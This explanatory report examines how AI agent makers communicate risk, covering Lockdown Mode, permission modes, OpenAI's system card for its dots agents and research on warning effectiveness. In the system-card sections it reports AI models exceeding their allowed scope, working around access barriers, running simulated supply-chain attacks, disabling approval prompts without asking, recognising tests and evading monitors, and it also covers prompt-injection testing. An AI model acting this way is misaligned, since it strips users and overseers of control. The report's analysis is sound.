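The help page also has a note that is missing from the announcement. OpenAI offers labeled features on an early-access basis, "outside of the standard representations and warranties" that it makes for its generally available services. It says users should turn the features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks. Whatever the note's legal effect, a person who sees a shield icon might expect a security risk but probably wouldn't guess that the label also means OpenAI promises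 less about how the feature will perform.

### Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT safer by switching the agent off

On the same day, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts how ChatGPT connects to outside systems. At first it was available only on certain ChatGPT plans for businesses, schools and healthcare organizations. OpenAI said it was for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and "not necessary for most users". On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones.

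Lockdown Mode targets the last step of a data theft, when an attacker who has hijacked ChatGPT tries to get the stolen data out, typically by making ChatGPT send a request to a website the attacker controls. With the mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request. It also can't download files or fetch images from the web, and on personal accounts it loses live access to connected services. These fixed restrictions don't depend on a model recognizing an attack, so an attacker can't get around them with cleverer wording.

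OpenAI acknowledges on its help page *Lockdown Mode* that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Under the question "Is prompt injection a major risk?", OpenAI calls it "a known security risk" but does not say whether the risk is major.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode. He uses "lethal trifecta" to mean the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and he thought the setting directly targeted the third part. He also concluded that, if the setting is needed, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data.

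Willison's conclusion seems right, though it doesn't show that the default settings are dangerous for most people. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, described the mode as a tool for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Ordinary users may never face a determined attacker, but those who have never opened the security menu have little reason to realize how much their safety depends on not facing one.

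Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode, deep research and the shopping agent rather than making them safer, so a user who wants any of them has to accept the default protection. It does not affect internet access in Codex, the feature OpenAI chose to illustrate its Elevated Risk label, though a cautious developer who turns on Lockdown Mode might easily assume that it does.

### What makes an agent stop and ask

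In daily use, users see warnings mainly as approval prompts. Either the model determines when a prompt appears, or software outside the model blocks certain actions until the user answers.

ChatGPT agent relied largely on the model, which OpenAI trained to ask before completing actions that affect the outside world, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

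These results are more reassuring about large purchases than about other actions. A user who has seen the agent ask before every purchase might reasonably expect it to ask before every email. OpenAI added a safeguard called Watch Mode that depends less on the model's judgment about each action. When the agent was on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The conversation had to stay open on the screen, but the user might not have been reading it.

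In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenClaw can check each command against a user-approved list and prompt the user about anything not on it. Such checks are more predictable than a model trained to ask first, but they produce many more prompts, many of them for harmless commands.

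Users who tire of the prompts can often choose an option such as "always allow", but what it permits varies so widely that someone who has learned its meaning in one product can badly misjudge it in another. When Matt Robb chose it for Muse, it let the agent give Robb's address to a stranger. In Windows, it gives the agent access to six folders. In recent versions of OpenClaw, it usually permits one exact command in the folder where the user approved it, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. For some outside tools, however, the same choice in OpenClaw permits any use of the tool.

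### Automatic approval has become the normal setting

Some agents let users turn off permission prompts, and the names of these modes vary from alarming to bland. In Claude Code, users do this by starting the program with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions", so they have to type the warning themselves. OpenClaw calls its equivalent "YOLO", for "you only live once", a joking reference to the risk. In OpenClaw's settings, the same mode is called "full".

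Both products also have an "auto" mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a safer alternative to skipping permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted at the time in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the second model blocks actions that go beyond the task, affect systems it doesn't recognize as trusted, or seem to result from hostile content.

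| Mode | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | Is it the default? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The user approves or refuses most commands | Formerly for everyone, now for some organizations |
| Claude Code, auto | A second model reviews it | On Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | It runs without a prompt | No |
| OpenClaw, ask | It runs if it is on the approved list; otherwise the user decides | No |
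| OpenClaw, auto | It runs if it is on the approved list; otherwise a second model allows it, refuses it or asks the user | No |
| OpenClaw, full ("YOLO") | It runs without an ordinary prompt | Yes, unless the agent works in a sandbox |

In March, Anthropic called the existing prompts "purposefully conservative", and developers had to turn auto mode on themselves. In July it made the mode available to everyone, and it has since made it the default on most subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Some organizations' accounts still start in Manual mode, the cautious setting. There, the terminal shows a line noting that auto mode isn't the default and which keys switch to it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

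Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permissions bypassed, and for those users a second model is better than nothing. For users who read each prompt carefully, auto mode removes a check. Anthropic thinks few people read them carefully, since users rejected only 3% of requests, but the low rejection rate could also mean that most requests were fine.

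From the start, OpenClaw's default mode, YOLO, has run commands without prompting the user for approval. OpenClaw's post *Safer Than YOLO* describes the mode as useful only in an environment that is already trusted, such as a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. But YOLO is also the default on an ordinary computer, and the same post says OpenClaw is "not changing the default today". Users can turn on auto mode instead, in which the second model could at first approve only low-risk commands. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, it can now approve medium-risk ones too.

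The setup warning therefore matters more in OpenClaw than in products that repeatedly prompt users for approval. A user who accepts the warning and keeps the default settings may never see a prompt before the agent runs a command. On its security page in May 2026, OpenClaw called this default "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". That is a fair reply to researchers who report the default as a bug, but it doesn't help users who expected a prompt.

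### How warnings disappear

Users remove many of the prompts themselves, sometimes without realizing how much they are giving up. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules amounted to nearly the same thing. A typical rule of this kind allows anything run through the programming language Python. It looks limited, but a Python program can delete files or send data just as other commands can. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so switching to it restores some of the checks users had removed.

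Companies can also soften a written warning after publishing it. In November 2025, Windows Central quoted Microsoft's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The 5 December version of the support page does not include that sentence. Microsoft still recommends reading the page and understanding the implications, but no longer makes understanding them a condition for turning the feature on.

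OpenClaw's documentation changed more. In May 2026, its security page said there is no "perfectly secure" setup, and *Exec approvals* said that "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". By November, *Security* opened by saying that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who keep them are "in good shape". The defaults it then describes limit who can reach the agent over a network or by chat. By default, the agent still did not ask before running commands. OpenClaw moved much of the older material to other pages, so the frank statements may survive there, but a reader who stops at the first page now gets a more comforting impression.

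Warnings can also disappear from a model's output while the product's screens and documents stay the same. The best measurement of this, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), covers chatbots rather than agents. It counted how often models gave a medical disclaimer, defined as an explicit statement that the model is not a medical professional and can't replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not count.

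The researchers collected 500 medical questions people commonly search for online, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they gave each item three times to models released from 2022 to 2025. They searched the answers for typical phrases and checked them by hand.

| Release year | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
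| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The rate of disclaimers clearly fell, but the fall looks steady partly because of which models the researchers tested. The figure for 2022 comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Much of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer 57.2% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 2.5% of the time. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The rate also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and their interactions, where a wrong answer can be just as dangerous.

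Sharma and colleagues report that the share of medical images for which AI models gave disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure looks wrong. They also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average of their rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%, which would mean that disclaimers fell by about half rather than almost disappearing.

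Sharma and colleagues could not tell why disclaimers became rarer. Models that were better at reading the images gave fewer of them, so developers may have decided that accurate models need fewer warnings. The decline could also be an accidental effect of training models to sound helpful and fluent. The researchers argue that even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, and they want a disclaimer in every medical answer. But readers may stop noticing a sentence that appears every time. An alternative is to warn more selectively, and the models in the study already gave more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones.

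The study also can't show everything patients saw. The researchers sent their questions through programming interfaces, so they could not count any fixed notice an app displays below the chat box. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

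## How much of what companies know reaches users?

OpenAI's dots are a useful case for tracing this because the company wrote about them at several levels of detail. Each of these always-on agents has its own cloud computer and browser, takes on recurring work and follows up without waiting for a new request. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, they can connect to more than 4,000 apps and went first to Pro and Business Premium subscribers.

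A subscriber who wanted to know the risks could read the launch page, a separate safety page, or the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots. OpenAI had also published a short summary of that card for the general public.

### The launch page promises control

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* begins by calling dots "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". The safety section is headed "You're always in control", the same assurance OpenAI gave with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and has subheadings on safeguards, permissions and approvals. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) has similar headings, such as "Clear rules for taking action" and "A separate check before dots act".

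No heading on either page names a danger. The paragraphs below may mention some, but many visitors read only the headings. Those visitors learn that protections exist and have to guess what they protect against, as with Meta's launch post for Muse.

The safety page was also hard to find at first. On launch day, its code included an instruction for search engines not to list it, while the launch page's code included an instruction to list that page. Anyone with a link could open the safety page, but someone searching the web to find out whether dots were safe would probably have missed it. This may have been an oversight that OpenAI soon corrected.

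TechSpot reported the main limits that OpenAI describes. When a dot does unrequested background research, it has read-only tools, so it cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action that follows from the research goes through a separate check. Purchases need the user's approval, and users have to change their own passwords. These are substantial protections, and the read-only rule should hold even if a hidden instruction hijacks the dot during its research. But customers cannot learn from this list of limits how dots behaved in testing.

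### OpenAI put the test results in an appendix

Those results are in the last section before the references in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Much of what OpenAI reports there is reassuring. To test for prompt injection, it sent dots simulated email in batches of 500. In each batch, 166 emails were attacks written by a language model with access to the rules dots follow. None of the 16,600 attacks in 100 batches succeeded. In a second test, the attacking model refined one email at a time using feedback from earlier failures, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

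These zeros are good results but weaker than they look. Emails in the same run are not independent trials, and zero failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, automated attackers of the same family as those in the test.

Human testers found more problems by posing as coworkers, marketplace sites and other agents and trying to make dots leak data or exceed their instructions. Many attempts failed, including all those to add outsiders to internal meetings, but others exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy, which sets when a dot must stop and ask, and found that this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

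OpenAI then wrote that it was continuing "to address known vulnerabilities" and considered the launch appropriate anyway. Its reason was that the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of setup, plus either advanced techniques or "highly permissive prompts" from the user. It did not say how many vulnerabilities remained or what an attacker could do with them.

A customer can unintentionally create one of those conditions. Someone who has just read that dots can "handle everything" may well tell a dot to get on with the work and stop asking questions. OpenAI tested dots under an instruction never to ask permission, and the new policy held up in those scenarios. Still, the passage contains practical advice to avoid giving a dot open-ended permission. Sam Altman gave similar advice about ChatGPT agent in 2025.

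### Dots overstepped more often in longer chains of tasks

The appendix also reports results on a danger that can arise without an attacker. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed from one task to the next without the user saying so. The dots had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

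None of the violations was severe. OpenAI defines the moderate ones as having limited consequences and says a reasonable user "may not strongly object" to them. Its examples are editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. Whether a user would object to the second example surely depends on the information, which could be as private as the divorce in Roh and colleagues' shopping study.

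The increase matters more than either figure. If every task carried the same independent chance of a violation, the rate for the shorter chains would imply about 14% for the longer ones. The observed rate was 19.7%, which may mean that dots lose track of their limits as tasks accumulate, though a gap of that size could also come from the small sample. An explicit reasoning budget improved the model's result on the longer chains. The longest chain had twelve tasks, and an agent that runs continuously will soon exceed that.

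In another test, OpenAI changed the conditions partway through a task, for example by revoking a permission, and dots did better when the change was explicit. They responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change of permission was explicit. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do. Users could act on this by telling a dot directly when a permission ends.

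OpenAI also tested what Astra does when it meets a barrier such as an "access denied" message. The model looked for a way around the barrier in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs, depending on how much simulated time it had. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the finished product's safeguards, some of which would plausibly have stopped the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had looked for a way around in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting.

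### The public summary replaces rates with comparisons

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out with the system card on 3 September, almost four weeks before dots. It repeats the card's opening nearly word for word, in seven points. Because it takes a few minutes to read, it is the most likely place for a curious customer to learn about Astra's weaknesses.

| Subject | Safety overview | System card |
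|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% estimated success within 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Unwanted actions in workplace apps | "Significantly less likely" than with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0% in deliberately difficult tests, against 8.0% |
| Serious misbehavior in replayed coding tasks | Roughly half as many flags | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 |
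| UK test of attacks outside the assigned task | Not mentioned | 60 of 499 runs in one setup |
| Signs that the model recognized a test | Not mentioned | 41.1% to 50.6% of samples in one outside evaluation |

"More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol" means little to someone who doesn't know how robust that model was. In the prompt injection test in the table, run by the security firm Gray Swan, a persistent attacker had a one-in-twelve chance of getting through, which is a large improvement but still a good deal of risk. In OpenAI's own test, Astra failed against 0.21% of indirect attacks. The two figures differ by a factor of 40 because the tests used different attacks and Gray Swan counts a scenario as lost if any of 15 attempts succeeds. Explaining this would have added a sentence or two to the public summary, which may be one reason OpenAI included neither figure.

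OpenAI does not appear to have left out the rates to hide bad news. It also left out that the 34 flags for serious misbehavior amount to 0.06% of tasks, a more flattering statistic than "roughly half as many". OpenAI also admits in the summary that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor and that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to.

But some of the omitted findings would have been useful to customers. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated email, messaging and sales software, with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The policy cut unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. It had no measurable effect on data leaks, which were at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these tests to be confusing, and dots have their own version of the policy, so the rates don't predict what a subscriber will experience. On a harder set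 of cases, OpenAI found severe misbehavior by dots in 0.84%. Still, a customer reassured by approval prompts would want to know that they helped much more with spending than with privacy in the Astra tests.

One of the 34 flagged cases directly involved approval prompts. OpenAI had used simulated tools to replay real requests from its employees. In this case, the user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the result. Without asking the user, Astra enabled every available action across the helper's connections to chat, source code and task lists, then turned off approval for individual actions and put the helper on its hourly schedule.

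OpenAI's marketing was less careful than either document. On 8 September, Friar (2026) called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post on the company's website. An aligned model is, roughly, one that does what its developers and users intend. The next day, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. The card's summary point on alignment now ends with a sentence about the limits of the tests, including the model's awareness that it is being tested, but the same point in the safety overview has no such sentence.

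Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In comments that OpenAI printed in the card, Apollo said it did not regard low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model so often expressed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

### A UK test complicates one of OpenAI's claims

The day before dots launched, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its own simulation results. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reported that Astra completed attacks on outside software projects in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks went beyond the task the institute had set.

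The test conditions make these rates a poor guide to what a dot will do in someone's inbox. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of the model, not of dots, before its public release. The institute turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity and simulated everything, so no real system was harmed. The task was a cybersecurity evaluation, which few subscribers will ask for. The institute also warned, as Constantin noted, that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation.

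OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In the institute's test, Astra left its scope to attack outsiders more than four times as often as the older model. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI relied on different tests, and Astra did much better in several of them. But a reader of the overview would think that all the evidence favored Astra.

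The system card gives a fuller but still incomplete account. OpenAI included a summary of the institute's findings there on 3 September, with a count of 60 in 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 in 500 where they more explicitly ruled it out. The first count is 12%, well below the 29.2% the institute later published, presumably because the two figures cover different sets of runs or different degrees of attack. The card's passage on this test has no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not tell that the newer model had done worse. OpenAI may not have had that comparison when it first published the card.

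### Experts pass on some findings and not others

A defender of OpenAI could reply that system cards are for researchers, reporters and corporate security staff, who turn them into advice that customers can benefit from without reading the cards. The card for Astra has almost a hundred figures, and few people would read it before letting an agent sort their mail.

Constantin's article appeared the day after the institute's post and gave the test's conditions and its result. Three weeks after the launch of dots, CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* explained the two main dangers to a general audience in plain language. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told the reporter that such agents "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond what users tell them to do. He does not trust Muse, dots or any other agent on the market with his email, bank details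 or health records, and he advised consumers to be careful about what they share. That warning is stricter and easier to follow than anything in the headings of OpenAI's own pages.

The findings specific to dots got less coverage. TechSpot covered the launch a day later and reported that OpenAI had just held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about its behavior. It quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, on the need to balance persistence against unauthorized actions, and recalled that Muse had given away a user's home address. But it did not mention the known vulnerabilities or the rising rate of violations in longer chains of tasks, both of which OpenAI had published on launch day.

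Three articles are too few to establish a pattern, and a reporter on a deadline can't be expected to search an appendix. Still, the articles suggest that reporters are more likely to highlight a simulated cyberattack, which has little to do with how most people will use a dot, than an agent that carries information into the wrong task, which is much closer to what could go wrong for a subscriber.

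Some customers also have an expert to rely on, but Pro subscribers do not. At companies, universities and healthcare organizations with the relevant plans, dots stay off until an administrator enables them, and that administrator has a professional reason to read the system card.

Experts can only work with what a company publishes. Outsiders cannot judge from the card whether the remaining vulnerabilities in dots are serious, because OpenAI describes how hard they are to exploit but not what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but a weaker one to withhold the number of open problems or the kind of harm they could cause, since neither would teach an attacker much.

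### Most agent developers publish less than OpenAI

Dots are unusually well documented. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, including chat products, browser agents and business tools. They chose products that act with real autonomy, have a substantial market or public profile, and are available to use without building software. They looked for public information on each product's design, capabilities and safety, and asked the developers for corrections.

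The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents it covered, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

Some of the dangers appear only in the finished product, so testing the model alone can miss them. OpenAI measured the effect of long chains of tasks by running Astra inside the software that makes it a dot. A test of the model's answers to single questions would not have found that effect. The survey can't show how much the other developers knew. Some may have run tests and kept the results, while others may never have run any. The outcome for customers is the same, and nobody can argue that experts will read the technical report, because in those cases there isn't one.

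Investors are another expert audience. Companies listed in the United States must tell them about their risks in an annual report called a 10-K. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many of the passages were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risks.

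The increase shows that lawyers and executives now think investors should hear about AI. It is much less informative about products like dots, because most of these companies don't sell agents but use AI or compete with firms that use it. The reports describe dangers to the business, so a customer's leaked inbox belongs in one only if lawsuits, fines or lost sales could cost shareholders a significant amount of money.

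## Do people notice, understand and heed warnings?

Even a warning that reaches the user's screen may not change what the user does. Researchers often use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, to find out why. In the version that Wogalter (2002) presents, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it, understand it, believe it and care enough to act. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) used the model to organize research on hazards at work in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, and computer scientists later adopted it for software.

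The table applies the model to Microsoft's warning about AI agents in Windows 11. The failures are hypothetical, but each is plausible on a family computer.

| Link | What has to happen | How the warning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The user takes the sender seriously | A parent assumes the warning is there to satisfy Microsoft's lawyers |
| Channel | The message reaches the person at risk | The parent sees the dialog, but a teenager uses the agent |
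| Attention | The user notices the message and keeps reading | The parent clicks through without opening the support page |
| Comprehension | The user understands the danger and what to do | The parent doesn't know what "cross-prompt injection" means |
| Beliefs | The user thinks the danger is real | The parent expects antivirus software to stop any attack |
| Motivation | The user cares enough to act | The parent wants the photos sorted tonight |
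| Behavior | The user takes the safe action | The parent means to pick "Ask every time" but picks "Allow Always" |

When a warning fails at one step, the later steps don't matter. For example, if the teenager never sees the dialog, Microsoft can't protect them by making its explanation of the attack clearer.

### Warnings that interrupt people get their attention

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared browser warnings that interrupted people with one that barely did. The researchers told 60 participants that the study was about online shopping. They had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards, and after each purchase sent them a phishing email that imitated the shop. All but two participants clicked a link in at least one of the emails, and most then saw a warning.

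An active warning blocks the page until the person chooses to leave or continue. The passive warning in the study was a small box that the person could only dismiss.

| Browser warning | Participants | Entered personal information on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning at all, largely because people missed it. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing at that moment dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once.

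Internet Explorer's active warning got people's attention, but they often didn't heed it. It resembled the page the browser displayed for an expired security certificate, a common and usually harmless problem. Half the participants who were shown it said they had seen it before, and people who recognized a warning were less likely to read all of it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. Another trusted the warning but said that, since the browser still let people continue, "I figured it couldn't be that bad". Users could easily reason the same way about an AI agent that a company sells with a warning.

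Two other participants closed the warning without reading it, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before giving up. They thought the website was broken. Both stayed safe because the easiest way to get rid of the warning was also the safe choice. Egelman and colleagues called this "failing safely". It is an exception to the C-HIP chain, since these participants avoided the danger without understanding it.

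The experiment was small, and the researchers grouped people by the browser they already used instead of assigning them at random. The emails also arrived just after a real purchase, which made them unusually convincing. Even so, the gap between none of 20 and nine of 10 is too large to dismiss. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label sits beside a control and, like the passive warning, doesn't interrupt anyone. An approval prompt interrupts the user, so it has a better chance of being noticed.

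### Few people read or understood Android's permission lists

Many agent warnings describe what the software will be able to do, rather than an attack it has found. A close precedent is the list of permissions that Android phones showed in 2011 before installing an app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others, whom they also watched installing apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The share was almost the same in the observations, where four of 24 people looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had once worried about apps that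 requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

Few people understood the permissions either. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about them correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. Some of the mistakes came from Android's design, which put the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". While 35% knew that this permission let an app place calls, 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

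Matt Robb made a similar mistake with Muse when he misjudged what "always allow" covered.

The study also found that some people used the lists well. A fifth of the interviewees could describe cancelling an installation because of the permissions it requested. Most also read other users' reviews, and a few had learned what a permission meant from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that this attentive minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. Programmers such as Simon Willison already do something similar for agents, but a reviewer can't know which accounts a reader will connect to an agent.

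### People heed browser warnings that are usually right

Laboratory studies like these led many security experts to conclude that people ignore warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested that view on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed real users in mid-2013, measuring how often people clicked through to the site.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
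|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded warnings about malicious software and phishing. Both browsers based these warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. Connection warnings were much less reliable, because a badly configured website could trigger one without any attack. People who had seen many false alarms may have had good reason to click through.

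Chrome also repeated the connection warning every time someone returned to a site, while Firefox could remember that the user had accepted it. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the extra warnings made Chrome users pay less attention, but they couldn't separate this effect from other differences between the browsers. For example, Chrome didn't let people click through warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures included fewer serious warnings.

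The study covered only people who shared usage data with the browser makers, and it could not show what they understood. It is still better evidence of what people do on their own computers than the laboratory studies are. Older studies tested warnings that the browsers later replaced, and in one of them more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting influenced their decision.

Technically skilled people were not reliably more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and using Linux is only a rough sign of skill. Many early users of agents like OpenClaw are probably technical too, so companies shouldn't assume that customers who can understand a warning will heed it.

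### A redesign changed behavior much more than understanding

Google then tried to fix Chrome's connection warning by rewriting it in short, plain sentences, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The old text said a website had presented a certificate from an issuer the computer did not trust. The new text said attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

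The researchers tested the text with 7,537 survey responses. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning risked getting malicious software or, correctly, having a hacker read their email. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%, which is about what people would score by guessing. The new text did not help people identify which data was at risk. When asked about a warning on a bank's website, 18% correctly chose bank statements whichever text they saw, and most people chose "All of the above".

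The researchers also changed the design. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They called this "opinionated design", meaning that the appearance of the warning promotes the safe choice. In a test on early versions of Chrome, they measured how often people heeded each version:

| Text | Design | Heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|
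| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

Almost all the improvement came with the new design. When Google released it to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the effect was not just a reaction to something new.

Felt and colleagues were still disappointed, because they cared more about people understanding the danger than obeying the warning. They also could not tell how many warnings involved a real attack, or how many people left only because they couldn't find the link to continue.

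For companies that sell agents, better buttons matter more than better wording only where the company knows which choice is safer. Leaving a suspicious website is nearly always safe and usually only a minor inconvenience. When an agent asks to send an email, refusing is safe too, but the user probably asked for the email. A company that made "Refuse" the prominent choice every time would steer people away from the work they wanted done.

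### Attention falls each time a warning appears

Habituation is the fall in attention to a warning as a person sees it repeatedly. Egelman and colleagues inferred it from what their participants said. Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed it in brain scans (fMRI). Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply when people saw the same warning again. The researchers concluded that habituation results from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a further study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found a dramatic drop in this activity after only the second viewing.

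These findings make it harder to blame users who click through. They also suggest that telling people to pay more attention won't help much.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people's attention to a warning recovers when they stop seeing it for a while. They scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between viewings by gaining a symbol or a red background, jiggling, or growing larger as they appeared.

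Attention recovered only partly overnight. People's eyes stopped an average of 9.1 times during each three-second viewing on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Each repetition within a day reduced the number of stops by an estimated 0.31 for a fixed warning and 0.20 for a changing one.

People in the scanner saw far more warnings than anyone does in normal life, and they had nothing at stake. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which people installed apps on mobile devices over three weeks and saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. They still heeded the warnings much less by the end, though the decline was smaller among those who saw changing warnings. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a press release about the research, reported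 that this group heeded warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean a fifth more often or 20 percentage points more often.

A company could vary an agent's approval prompts in the same way, which would probably help people notice them. But someone who looks at a prompt still has to work out whether the action is safe.

### People approve most of what an agent asks to do

Anthropic has published the clearest figures on approval prompts for an AI agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early post about the company's coding agent, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, though most of the commands were probably harmless.

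Anthropic tested whether people would catch a dangerous command by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

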